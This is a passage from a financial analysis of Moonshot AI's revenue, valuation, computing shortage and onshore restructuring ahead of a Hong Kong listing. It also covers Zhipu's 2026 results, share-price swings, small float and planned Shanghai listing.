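| August 2026 | Above $1 billion | Above $83 million | 杨, citing Bloomberg |
| End of 2026 | $2 billion (target) | About $167 million | 杨, citing Bloomberg |

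Growth was already fast before K3, at about 22% a month from April to June. Between June and August it averaged more than 80% a month. This jump fits a social media post from 18 July, the day after the launch, in which Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote that ARR from enterprise customers had multiplied and had its largest one-day rise ever. A day's sales are weak evidence of how much customers will spend in a year, and some of August's revenue may have come from developers who were only trying K3 out. The year-end target requires much slower growth than the summer's. Doubling in four months takes about 19% a month, slightly less than Moonshot managed in the spring.

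Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was 167 times its June ARR, 50 times its August ARR and 25 times its target. For an investor to earn 20% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $124 billion at the end, ignoring any new shares. If the stock market then valued companies like Moonshot at ten times ARR, it would need an ARR of $12.4 billion.

| Starting ARR | $50 billion ÷ ARR | Annual growth needed for five years |
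|---|---|---|
| $300 million (June) | 167 | 111% |
| $1 billion (August) | 50 | 66% |
| $2 billion (target) | 25 | 44% |

These growth rates depend heavily on the multiple of ten times ARR. If investors paid only five times ARR, Moonshot's ARR would have to grow by 90% a year from its August level.

Investors in Moonshot's earlier rounds this year valued the company at about 100 times ARR. The valuation was just over $10 billion in February, shortly before ARR passed $100 million, and $20 billion in the spring, when ARR was around $200 million. In July, the valuation was $31.5 billion and ARR was $300 million. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) also described a $30 billion valuation as 100 times ARR.

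The last round broke this pattern. Moonshot decided on a $50 billion valuation in July, when its latest reported ARR was $300 million and the price looked high. By the time the round closed, ARR had more than tripled. At the earlier multiple of 100, the company would have been worth $100 billion, but the valuation stayed at $50 billion. Moonshot may have been unwilling to reopen terms it had already offered. Investors may also have doubted that August's sales would last, and a multiple of 100 is hard to sustain as a company grows.

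### What ARR leaves out

Moonshot's recognised revenue for 2026 will be far below its year-end ARR. If revenue grew at a steady rate between the reported months and ARR then reached the $2 billion target at year-end, Moonshot would take in about $720 million from March to December. January and February would add at most about $17 million if sales in those months were no higher than in March. A $50 billion valuation would be nearly 70 times the year's revenue, compared with 25 times the year-end ARR.

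LatePost points out that Chinese AI companies use "ARR" for two different things. Annual recurring revenue traditionally refers to software subscriptions, which bring in fairly stable monthly income and have renewal rates that make future sales easier to predict. An annual run rate takes all recent revenue, including API use and even one-off projects, and extends it over a year. Moonshot gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API, so its figure is much closer to a run rate.

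Moonshot designed its API to work with software written for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, which saves developers most of the work of switching to K3. The same compatibility makes it easy to switch back or move to a cheaper Chinese model. Moonshot has not disclosed how many customers stay or whether they spend more over time. If half of August's API customers left within a year, the company would have to replace their spending before its revenue could grow.

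ARR also excludes costs. A traditional software company can serve another subscriber for very little, but every request to K3 uses computing power, and LatePost describes the cost of additional revenue as high. That cost depends largely on how busy the chips are. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 produced about 62 tokens a second per user at launch. At API prices, a user would pay about $3.35 for an hour of continuous output at that speed. If Moonshot rented 64 chips at a hypothetical $3 an hour each, it would need about 57 such users at once to cover the $192 hourly rent, excluding what they paid for input. It would make a healthy profit with several hundred users but lose money if only twenty were active at night.

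Subscriptions carry a different risk. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so those who run coding agents all day can cost more to serve than they pay.

Even a profitable API would not make Moonshot profitable, because the company also has to train its next models and pay its researchers. It has not published its profit or loss or its infrastructure spending, but its fundraising gives a rough idea of the scale. It raised $7.4 billion from January to July, around 25 times its June ARR. It may not have spent much of that yet, but it clearly does not expect sales alone to pay for its expansion.

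### The shortage of computing power

On the evening of 19 July, two days after launching K3, Moonshot temporarily suspended new subscriptions to save computing power for existing paying customers, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Few companies turn buyers away just after their most successful launch, so the shortage of computing power must have been severe. The August ARR may therefore understate what Moonshot could have sold with more chips.

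K3 is impractical to run on a small scale. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which must exchange data very quickly because the experts that process a single token may be spread across many of them. To widen the choice of hardware, Moonshot stores the experts' weights in a compact four-bit format that several kinds of chip can handle.

US export rules restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. According to the notes to its benchmark results, Moonshot ran some tests on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The official version of one of those tests specifies the H100. Moonshot also tested how well K3 writes software for chips from another manufacturer, which it did not name. These tests don't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3.

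The US government suspects that Moonshot also has access to much better hardware. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had access to GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training its models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) carries his statement, in which he also accused the company of copying an American model. If he is right about the chips, Moonshot could lose some of its computing power if Washington tightens enforcement, and investors would need to know how much.

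Moonshot would spend most of any new capital on computing, as it had planned to do with its February funding. It needs more capacity both to serve customers and to develop its next models, according to LatePost. The two uses compete for the same chips, and only serving customers brings in revenue immediately. But K3 more than tripled Moonshot's ARR in two months, so cutting back on training to serve more customers could reduce later revenue.

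Money will not fully solve Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity if the company cannot buy enough good chips. Licensing K3 to cloud companies would help, because they would run it on their own chips. A deal with Microsoft, Amazon or Google would let Moonshot earn money from customers it lacks the capacity to serve, with K3 running on American hardware that Moonshot could not legally import.

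## Moonshot's move onshore and the approvals its listing needs

Moonshot hopes to pay for more chips by selling shares in Hong Kong, but first it has to change which company its investors own. For three years, foreign funds owned shares in a Cayman Islands company that had contractual control of the Beijing company that develops Kimi. In 2026 Chinese regulators became much less willing to let companies with this arrangement list, and since May Moonshot has been moving its shareholders into the Beijing company.

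### Why Moonshot had a Cayman parent

Most foreign venture funds raise and invest dollars. They can buy preferred shares in a Cayman company under familiar laws and sell them to another fund without moving money through China. Offshore companies can also give founders' shares extra votes, as Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong* notes.

Moonshot's Cayman company held the mainland business through a VIE, according to TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. Founders use VIEs because of limits on foreign ownership. One limit prevents foreigners from owning more than 50% of a company that provides value-added telecoms services, which include many online businesses. The cap has a few exceptions, such as e-commerce. HKEX's *監管概覽*, the regulatory overview in another applicant's draft prospectus, describes the cap and a pilot scheme,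 announced in April 2024, that lifts it for some services in Beijing and three other places. Moonshot may therefore have needed its VIE less in 2026 than when it started.

Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that Yang was the registered owner of 78.968% of Moonshot's mainland company, while Alibaba, Tencent and others had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side. Yang's stake did not entitle him to 79% of the company's value, because contracts passed control and profits to the Cayman parent.

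### How the structure became an obstacle

Offshore structures were becoming less common before regulators turned against them. China cleared 69 Hong Kong listings in 2024, and 31 of those companies had an offshore parent. In 2025, 29 of 131 did, according to figures from the law firm Han Kun in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*. GMT8 Press counts 27 red-chip companies among the 186 that applied to the exchange between January and 18 March 2026.

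VIEs were even rarer. Only 28 of the 470 filings the CSRC had received by 17 April 2026 involved one, counting from 2023, when it began requiring companies to file before listing abroad. The route was still open in January, when MiniMax listed with a Cayman parent and a VIE. But Caixin found that after clearing the Hangzhou company Manycore Tech on 12 February, the CSRC approved no other VIE listing for more than two months.

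In March, the CSRC confirmed that it had advised some red-chip companies to unwind their structures. Three people told Reuters that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning body, had prompted the advice because it worried about how such companies spent the money they raised. Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026), which carried the story, also reports that bankers expected delays of at least six months and thought some companies would abandon their listings because of the cost.

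The Manus case also made an offshore parent look less useful. In December 2025, Meta announced that it had bought Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore. In a one-sentence statement on 27 April, the NDRC banned the roughly $2 billion purchase and ordered the companies to undo it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). This was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under security rules that took effect in 2021, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, which suggests that the NDRC cared about where the technology came from, not where the company was registered.

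If Beijing can undo the sale of a Singapore company like Manus, a Cayman registration offers foreign investors less protection than they may have assumed, even though the Manus order does not govern listings and Moonshot was not selling itself to a foreign buyer. The CSRC's campaign began before the order, in 2025, according to a banker who spoke to ION Analytics, but the purchase of Manus may have hardened it. In March, a lawyer cited the deal as proof that Chinese authorities struggle to supervise a company with headquarters abroad. In April, at least three investment houses were discussing with founders whether to dismantle their offshore companies, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald.

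Moonshot first sought an exemption to keep its VIE, an arrangement the CSRC often asks companies to justify, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*, which cites Bloomberg. None of the accounts describes a formal refusal. Moonshot seems to have concluded that it had little chance and dropped the request.

StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer founded in 2023, agreed to move onshore sooner, converting its main company on the mainland into a joint-stock company on 3 April, nearly four months before Moonshot did. Its backers include funds linked to Shanghai's city and district governments, and three people told Reuters that it considered a mainland structure more suitable for that reason, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO*. State shareholders need official approval to invest abroad,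 and regulators can reasonably ask why a company with so much domestic money needs a Cayman parent. Moving onshore was harder for Moonshot, which at that point had raised most of its money offshore and had more investors to renegotiate with. Moonshot's case for an exemption then weakened as China Mobile and the National AI Industry Investment Fund invested.

### Control of AI companies, or simpler supervision?

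The CSRC describes its policy as routine. It said some red-chip companies had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks", and that it had told only a "small number" to unwind. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, also saw the measure mainly as quality control. Frank Bi of the law firm Ashurst told ION Analytics that an H-share company is easier to supervise because it is incorporated in China, so the authorities can deal with the listed company directly.

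The mix of companies waiting to list supports this reading. A lawyer said the order to restructure covered applications already under review, and the red-chip applicants waiting in March included a butcher and grocery chain, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand. A policy aimed only at strategic technology would not need to cover these companies.

Other advisers thought the policy was about control. A banker told ION Analytics that Beijing wanted to keep crucial assets out of offshore holding companies, particularly AI data, models and computing power, and biotech companies' genetic and clinical data. Some advisers thought Beijing also wanted to discourage US funds from investing in strategic industries and to slow the flow of capital out of the country.

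Moving a company onshore can give regulators both clearer share registers and more control, and Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributes both motives to Chinese officials. For AI developers, control explains more of what happened, because a regulator that only wanted clearer share registers would not have needed to reverse the sale of Manus. But Beijing has not pushed foreign money out of Moonshot, whose dollar funds may remain shareholders of the mainland company. It seems to want foreign investment in AI held under Chinese law, where it can see who owns what and block a sale.

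Moonshot's timetable is safer if the CSRC mainly wants simpler supervision, because it should then clear the company once the new structure is in order. If the CSRC wants control, it can also consider who the shareholders are and where the models and data are held, so finishing the restructuring may not be enough. Moonshot appears to have planned for this, since the Financial Times reported, according to 杨, that the company was bringing in state-linked investors to help win approval.

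### The unwinding, step by step

In the week of 18 May, Moonshot told its shareholders by email that it would begin to dismantle the red-chip structure. It planned to set up a joint venture, a mainland company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders, so that the dollar funds that had invested in it could keep their investments.

The mainland company became a joint-stock company on 29 July. KrASIA reports that Moonshot had expected to finish part of the restructuring around then.

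Moonshot was still restructuring its ownership when it applied to the Hong Kong exchange in early September, according to *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (杨, 2026). Applying before the restructuring was finished seems to have saved time but left regulators to examine a company whose shareholders were changing.

On 13 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was winding down the Cayman company. Under the plan, as relayed in 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), the company would buy back the early investors' shares, and those investors would put the money into the main mainland company. Sacra's summary of the same report describes the restructuring as nearly complete. Neither account gives a completion date or the number of investors who had already moved.

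Caixin estimated that fully dismantling a VIE takes six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. Counting from the May email, Moonshot would finish between mid-November 2026 and mid-May 2027. The Journal's report suggests it is near the fast end of that range. At the slow end, it would miss its planned first-quarter listing.

### What changes for a foreign fund

Suppose a US fund paid $10 million for 1% of the Cayman company in 2023. At a $50 billion valuation, that stake is worth $500 million. The fund now has to exchange its Cayman shares for mainland ones, and the result depends heavily on the price the two companies use for the exchange.

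If the Cayman company buys the shares back at full value, the fund makes a gain of $490 million. China normally taxes a foreign company's gains on Chinese shares at 10%, and it can apply the tax to a sale of offshore shares if it decides that the real asset is a Chinese business. In that case:

tax = 10% × (500 − 10) = $49 million

left to reinvest = 500 − 49 = $451 million

new stake = 451 ÷ 50,000 = 0.9%

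The fund has sold nothing to an outsider, but it must find $49 million elsewhere or accept a smaller stake. If the companies instead use the original price of $10 million for both steps, the fund makes no gain, keeps its 1% and owes any tax only when it sells the mainland shares. But the tax authorities would have to accept a price of $10 million for a stake worth $500 million.

Moonshot has not published the buy-back price. It is very unlikely to have paid every investor full value in cash at once. If investors holding half the company sold at the $50 billion valuation, the Cayman company would need $25 billion, more than three times what Moonshot raised from January to July. A lower price, or a series of smaller buy-backs that reuse the same cash, is more likely.

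The fund's rights change as well:

| | Before, in the Cayman company | After, in the mainland company |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on the Kimi business | Through contracts with the VIE | Direct share ownership |
| Special rights, such as selling shares back to the company | Set out in offshore agreements | Need renegotiating under Chinese law |
| Private sale to another fund | Offshore, in dollars | May fall under China's exchange controls |
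| Sale after the IPO | Once any lock-up ends, often six months | After at least twelve months |

The fund gains a more secure claim on the business but has a harder time getting its money out. Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities Futures Professional Association told Reuters that exchange controls and the twelve-month lock-up would give foreign investors less flexibility. A lawyer quoted by ION Analytics said the authorities would also see foreign investors' exits more clearly.

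Moonshot may have softened this, since investors may still be able to trade in dollars through entities outside the mainland, according to 钛媒体. The reports do not explain how such trades would work, or whether a fund could sell to another foreign fund as easily as before. TNW also asks whether Moonshot will have to rewrite its dollar funding agreements in renminbi, and the company has not publicly answered.

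### The approvals that remain

Moving onshore does not spare Moonshot any of the usual listing approvals, and the move itself involves several Chinese authorities.

| Step | Who decides | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' consent to the listing | Moonshot's investors | The company sent out the resolution in July; the result is not public |
| Registration of investors' mainland shares and the money they bring in | China's company registry, and banks under foreign-exchange rules | The transfer was under way in mid-November |
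| Notice that the overseas listing filing is complete | CSRC | No report of a notice |
| Conversion of existing investors' shares into H shares | CSRC | No report |
| Permission to list | Hong Kong exchange's Listing Committee, with the Securities and Futures Commission | Application reportedly made in September; no report of a hearing |

Existing investors need the conversion because pre-IPO shares in a mainland company do not automatically trade in Hong Kong. Without it, a fund could not sell its shares on the exchange even after its lock-up ended. A company can request the conversion in its IPO filing with the CSRC.

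The CSRC's notice is the most important approval still missing. The CSRC can consult other ministries before it decides, so the reported data-security investigations could delay the listing even if everyone accepts the new structure.

By early December, there appeared to be no public sign of the CSRC's notice or a hearing. This is only weak evidence of a problem, because Moonshot filed confidentially in Hong Kong, and a company that does so may ask the CSRC to delay publishing its mainland filing. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether a first-quarter listing is realistic. To list by the end of March, Moonshot would have to finish the transfer, receive the CSRC's notice, pass the hearing and sell its shares to investors.

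### A second listing in Shanghai

A mainland company can also sell shares on a mainland exchange. On 10 September, the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot might list in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. In 杨's account of the story, one person said Moonshot told investors in July, after discussing the Hong Kong IPO with them, that it intended to list on the mainland afterwards. Another person said the company might choose the STAR Market, where DeepSeek also plans to list, and that talks would start soon.

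Within the hour, an unnamed person told the newspaper STAR Market Daily that the story was untrue, according to DoNews' *月之暗面否认两地上市传闻* (2026). An AI model wrote that brief, which also claims that Moonshot was not preparing for any public offering, contrary to several reports about its Hong Kong application. The denial carries some weight, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the story had two. Both versions could be roughly right if Moonshot had mentioned the idea to investors without deciding on it.

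Government policy made a second listing plausible. Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026) reports that in August the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to support Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares and bonds on the mainland.

The coverage gives three reasons for the plan. Ruberry cites Moonshot's need for cash, noting that Chinese AI developers raise far less than their American rivals. This reason is the most convincing because a second listing would let Moonshot sell shares to mainland investors who cannot easily buy them in Hong Kong. However, a second listing after the Hong Kong IPO would come too late to help with K3's immediate shortage of computing power.

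People who spoke to the South China Morning Post also pointed to weak prices for AI shares in Hong Kong. Selling shares at a low price would make existing shareholders give up more of the company for the same money. Moonshot could raise less in Hong Kong and sell more shares in Shanghai later, if investors there would pay more.

Their other reason was the crowded Hong Kong queue. More than 400 companies were waiting to list at the end of January, and by mid-March there were more than 530 applications, according to the exchange's data. Investors were still buying, and companies had raised $41.2 billion in Hong Kong IPOs by mid-August, more than the $37 billion raised in all of 2025. But the rush worried regulators, who warned bankers in September against bringing "low-quality" companies to market, Ruberry notes, citing the Financial Times.

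A later listing in Shanghai would not move Moonshot up that queue. At most, it would let Moonshot make its Hong Kong offering smaller and easier to sell in a crowded market, because the company could raise more money on the mainland afterwards. The queue would be a good reason to list in Shanghai first, but none of the sources suggested doing that.

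## Zhipu (Z.ai) after its January 2026 listing

Zhipu has already done much of what Moonshot is planning. It is a Beijing AI developer incorporated in mainland China. Its H shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026, and it wants a second listing in Shanghai. It publishes accounts and a monthly count of its shares, so outsiders can check far more about it than about Moonshot. Its market value has still swung widely, from about $6.6 billion at its January offer price to $128 billion in late June and $21 billion in late November.

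Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University, and his team founded Zhipu in June 2019, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). The company uses the name Z.ai abroad. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and has since renamed itself Z.AI Co., Ltd. Its open-weight GLM models are strongest at coding and long tasks.

Until this year Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own servers, which suits companies and public bodies that want to keep their data in-house. It had more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025, according to a summary of its prospectus by etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service. Zhipu had 6.6% of the Chinese market for general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, ranking first among independent developers and second overall.

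In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling it certain US technology without a licence. Zhipu now relies heavily on Chinese chips. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a cluster of more than 100,000 of them and an 80% fall in the cost of producing a token since the start of the year. Both figures are for running finished models for customers, not for training new ones.

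### The January offering

Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million). Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised the offering's sponsor, put the valuation at about HK$51 billion ($6.55 billion). Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). The difference matches the value of the 5.6 million extra shares that the banks could issue if demand was strong.

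Zhipu was a mainland joint-stock company, so it had no offshore parent to dismantle. Its earlier backers, including Legend Capital, Qiming Venture Partners, Ant Group and Meituan, had invested roughly $1.15 billion. Meituan later led Moonshot's spring round. Zhipu listed under Chapter 18C, and its prospectus carried a warning that companies listed under that chapter are hard to value and may have inflated valuations.

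The warning was reasonable. Revenue had grown from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 312 million yuan in 2024, but the net loss in 2024 was 2.96 billion yuan. The offer price valued Zhipu at about 150 times its 2024 revenue. Hong Kong investors still applied for more than 1,159 times the shares available to them. Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that the stock closed its first day up about 12%, at HK$130.60, while China Daily gives the closing price as HK$131.50.

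### Sales and losses

Zhipu's first annual results as a listed company disappointed analysts. Revenue for 2025 more than doubled to 724 million yuan ($105 million), but they had expected 756 million. They had also expected a loss of 3.76 billion yuan, China Daily reported, and the actual loss was 4.7 billion. Mo and Chen (2026), writing for Reuters, give the split between installed models and cloud services, which reversed within six months:

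| Million yuan | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| of which cloud services and API | 190 | 29 | 825 |
| of which models on customers' servers | 534 | 162 | 129 |
| Gross margin | 41% | 50% | 26% |
| Net loss | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |

Zhipu's main business, like Moonshot's, is now selling access to its models through an API. This is less profitable than its old business because Zhipu pays for the computing behind every request, and the company's gross margin has roughly halved in a year. The API's own margin, however, rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

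Zhipu's net loss shrank, but its adjusted loss for the half-year grew by 12%, to 1.96 billion yuan. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue.

Zhipu reported that its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of 2026 while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold, a combination few Chinese developers could claim. But in August it released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. The Standard notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices too, so the higher average may not last.

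Zhipu's accounts also make it possible to check an ARR figure, which is rare. With its annual results at the end of March, Zhipu reported an API ARR of about 1.7 billion yuan ($250 million). Doubling its API revenue for the first half gives 1.65 billion yuan. January's sales were presumably lower than March's, so the second quarter's sales must have been somewhat higher than the first quarter's. But if the March figure was right, sales cannot have tripled between March and June, as Moonshot says its own did. Either Zhipu's growth slowed in the spring, or its ARR included money that it could not yet book as revenue. Nobody outside Moonshot has been able to check its $1 billion ARR in the same way.

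### The share price in 2026

Zhipu's stock had its first big rise in February. On 12 February the company released GLM-5 and raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. Two days later DoNews reported that the stock had gained 320% since listing. By 29 May it had reached HK$1,993.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 17 June. Its shares rose 12.6% that day and 26.1% the next, to HK$2,094, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). On 22 June its market capitalisation passed HK$1 trillion. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, links the rise to the model, which ranked second worldwide on one test of web development.

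The model was probably only part of the reason. On the day of its release, the chairman of the CSRC said Shanghai would open an easier listing route for AI developers, and the CSRC's website showed that Zhipu's preparations for a Shanghai listing had reached their final check. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, says the gap left by Anthropic's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 helped give Zhipu a rare chance to raise money, and asks whether the company could justify a $128 billion valuation.

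By 26 June the price had fallen back to HK$2,092 after dropping more than 10% in a morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱跌超10%* (2026). The cornerstone investors' lock-up ended on 8 July, part of a wave of expiries that would free shares worth $11.5 billion, according to Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026). A day later Zhipu set out to raise HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares, about seven times what it had raised in January. Cao's *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the share price, although investors often mark a stock down when a company issues more of it.

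In early September Zhipu was worth about $66 billion, ten times its value at listing but half its June peak. On 6 October the shares rose more than 5% on news that Amazon's cloud service had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue based on use, according to a headline on 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026). Moonshot had been seeking the same kind of agreement from Amazon since August.

Zhipu's stock did worse in November. 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026) reported a price of HK$412.20 on 13 November, and a week later it was HK$323.60, when technology shares across Hong Kong were falling. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on the evening of 23 November. The stock rose 15% the next morning, then lost the whole gain and fell 3%. 钛媒体 also reported an enlargement of the Hang Seng Tech Index that day, but did not name Zhipu as a new member.

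The table sets the market value against revenue. For dates from June onwards, the revenue is that of the twelve months to June 2026:

724 + 954 − 191 = 1,487 million yuan, or about $221 million

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value | Multiple of revenue | Source for the price or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | HK$116.20 | $6.6 billion | 150 (2024 revenue) | Baker McKenzie |
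| 18 June | HK$2,094 | $120 billion | 540 | 财新网 |
| 22 June | Above HK$2,240 | $128 billion | 580 | Feng |
| Early September | About HK$1,060 | $66 billion | 300 | Press reports |
| 13 November | HK$412.20 | $26 billion | 117 | 东方财富网 |
| 24 November | HK$329.40 | $21 billion | 93 | 每日经济新闻 |

The swings continued into December. During trading, the stock was down more than 11% on 25 November, then up more than 12% on the 26th, 20% on the 27th and 12% on 4 December, according to 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. Even after its long fall, it traded in late November at nearly three times the offer price.

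### How few shares trade

Very few of Zhipu's shares could change hands, so its market capitalisation of HK$1 trillion did not mean that investors had put enormous sums into the company. Cornerstone investors had committed about HK$3 billion to the January offering (Pandaily, *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*, 2025), which left less than a third of the offering for everyone else. Chinese company law barred all the earlier shareholders from selling for a year.

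In mid-June, investors could therefore trade about 17 million shares, or 3.9% of the company. The number has since grown. 中财网's *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), a copy of Zhipu's filing with the exchange, gives 263.1 million H shares and 224.5 million unlisted ones at the end of November. With the offering's terms and the Knowledge Atlas Technology filing for January, those totals break down roughly as follows:

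| Shares | Number | Part of the company | When holders can sell in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO shares without a lock-up | 17 million | 3.5% | Since January 2026 |
| Cornerstone investors' shares | 26 million | 5.3% | Since July 2026 |
| Issued since mid-June 2026 | 42 million | 8.6% | Now, unless the buyers agreed to wait |
| H shares held since before the IPO | 178 million | 36.6% | From January 2027 |
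| Unlisted shares | 225 million | 46.0% | Only if they become H shares |

When so few shares can be traded (a small "float"), the price can rise quickly. If funds had wanted to buy 2 million Zhipu shares on one day in June, they would have needed less than half a percent of the company but nearly 12% of the shares then available. Most holders had large gains and hoped for more, so the funds would have had to keep raising their bids until enough holders sold. Market value counts every share at the last price paid, including the 96% that nobody could trade. On 18 June the price rose by HK$434, which added HK$193 billion to Zhipu's market value, although all the tradable shares together were worth only about HK$36 billion.

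A small float also weakens the usual checks on a price. Investors who think a stock is too expensive can borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for less, but few shares are available to borrow. If an index adds the company, the funds that track the index have to buy at any price. Many indexes limit this effect by counting only the shares that can trade.

A small float can make a share price fall as fast as it rises. On 24 November, investors traded more than HK$2.9 billion of Zhipu shares, about a tenth of the float, before 11:20 a.m., and the price moved within a range of nearly 20%.

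The timing of the fall fits this explanation. Between 18 June and 24 November, the float grew roughly fivefold and the price dropped 84%. Other events in those months may also have contributed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, competitors cut prices, and technology shares fell in November. A small float also only amplifies the effect of investors' buying and selling, so it does not raise a price by itself.

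Zhipu used its high share price to raise cash. Besides selling new shares, it issued bonds that investors can exchange for stock. The bonds pay no interest, fall due in 2027 and have a face value of 20.1 billion yuan, or about $3 billion. Investors can convert them at HK$892.50 a share, nearly three times the price in November. Unless the stock rises to that level or Zhipu agrees new terms with investors, it will have to repay more than thirteen times its past year's revenue in cash. It may still have much of the money the bonds raised, but it was losing more than 300 million yuan a month in the first half.

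### The Shanghai listing

Within weeks of its Hong Kong debut, Zhipu was preparing for a mainland listing. DoNews reported in February that the company hoped to benefit from the higher valuations Shanghai investors often give.

On 1 June Zhipu announced that its board had approved a plan to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the STAR Market. It would spend 12 billion yuan on new models, 2 billion on its cloud platform and the rest on working capital. Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June.

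Before applying, a company must go through "coaching", in which a securities firm trains its directors in the rules and checks how the company is run. The CSRC's local office then reviews the result. In early July, some Chinese media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from this process. Zhipu called the reports seriously untrue and said the coaching was complete, according to *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可, 2026).

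The listing rules have also become more favorable. The STAR Market's fifth listing standard lets a company list on its market value and research progress instead of its profits. By mid-2025, 20 companies had used it, all of them drug developers. In June, the CSRC promised to extend the standard to AI models, according to *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了*, which 智谱资讯 (2026) reposted from a business newspaper. This gives loss-making companies like Zhipu a clear way to list.

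Yet by early December there appeared to be no public sign that the Shanghai exchange had accepted an application. The fall in the share price may be one reason. The plan allows Zhipu to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares. In June, when the stock traded around HK$2,000, it could have raised the full 15 billion yuan by selling close to the minimum. At 24 November's price, even the maximum would bring in only about 11 billion:

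price needed to raise 15 billion yuan = 15 billion ÷ 38.8 million = 387 yuan, or about HK$450

Shanghai investors might pay that much, since it is only 37% above the Hong Kong price. But Zhipu would have to sell a stake about four times as large as it would have in June. The plan would also raise less than the company owes on its bonds.

### Zhipu as a guide to Moonshot's price

Zhipu was worth $66 billion in early September, when Moonshot was closing its funding round at a $50 billion valuation, so Moonshot's price looked cautious by comparison. By 24 November, Zhipu had lost more than two-thirds of that value. Investors asked to buy into Moonshot at $50 billion can now buy shares in a listed competitor valued at less than half as much, and can sell them the next day.

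If Moonshot's figures are right, its sales are much higher than Zhipu's. Moonshot's ARR was more than $1 billion in August, while Zhipu's first-half revenue was equivalent to $284 million a year. Zhipu's market value in late November was 73 times its annualized first-half revenue, and the same multiple would value Moonshot at $73 billion. But Zhipu's sales have probably grown since June. If they have doubled, the multiple is only 36, which would value Moonshot at $36 billion. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation falls between these two figures, so the comparison neither supports it nor rules it out until Zhipu's next results show how fast Zhipu has been growing.

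Zhipu's early trading is a much weaker guide. Its banks priced the company at $6.6 billion, and less than six months later the market valued it at nearly twenty times as much. Moonshot's stock could rise for the same reason. If it sold $5 billion of shares at a $50 billion valuation and cornerstone investors bought as large a portion as they did in Zhipu's offering, less than 3% of the company would trade at first. A market value of $100 billion in those months would be weak evidence of what investors would pay for the remaining shares.

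The more immediate risk is that Zhipu's lock-up ends in January, in the quarter when Moonshot hopes to list. Holders can then sell 178 million shares, which were worth about $7.5 billion at the 24 November price, 50% more than the most Moonshot reportedly hopes to raise. Many of the holders paid far less than the current price, so they could still sell at a large profit.

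## MiniMax after its January 2026 listing

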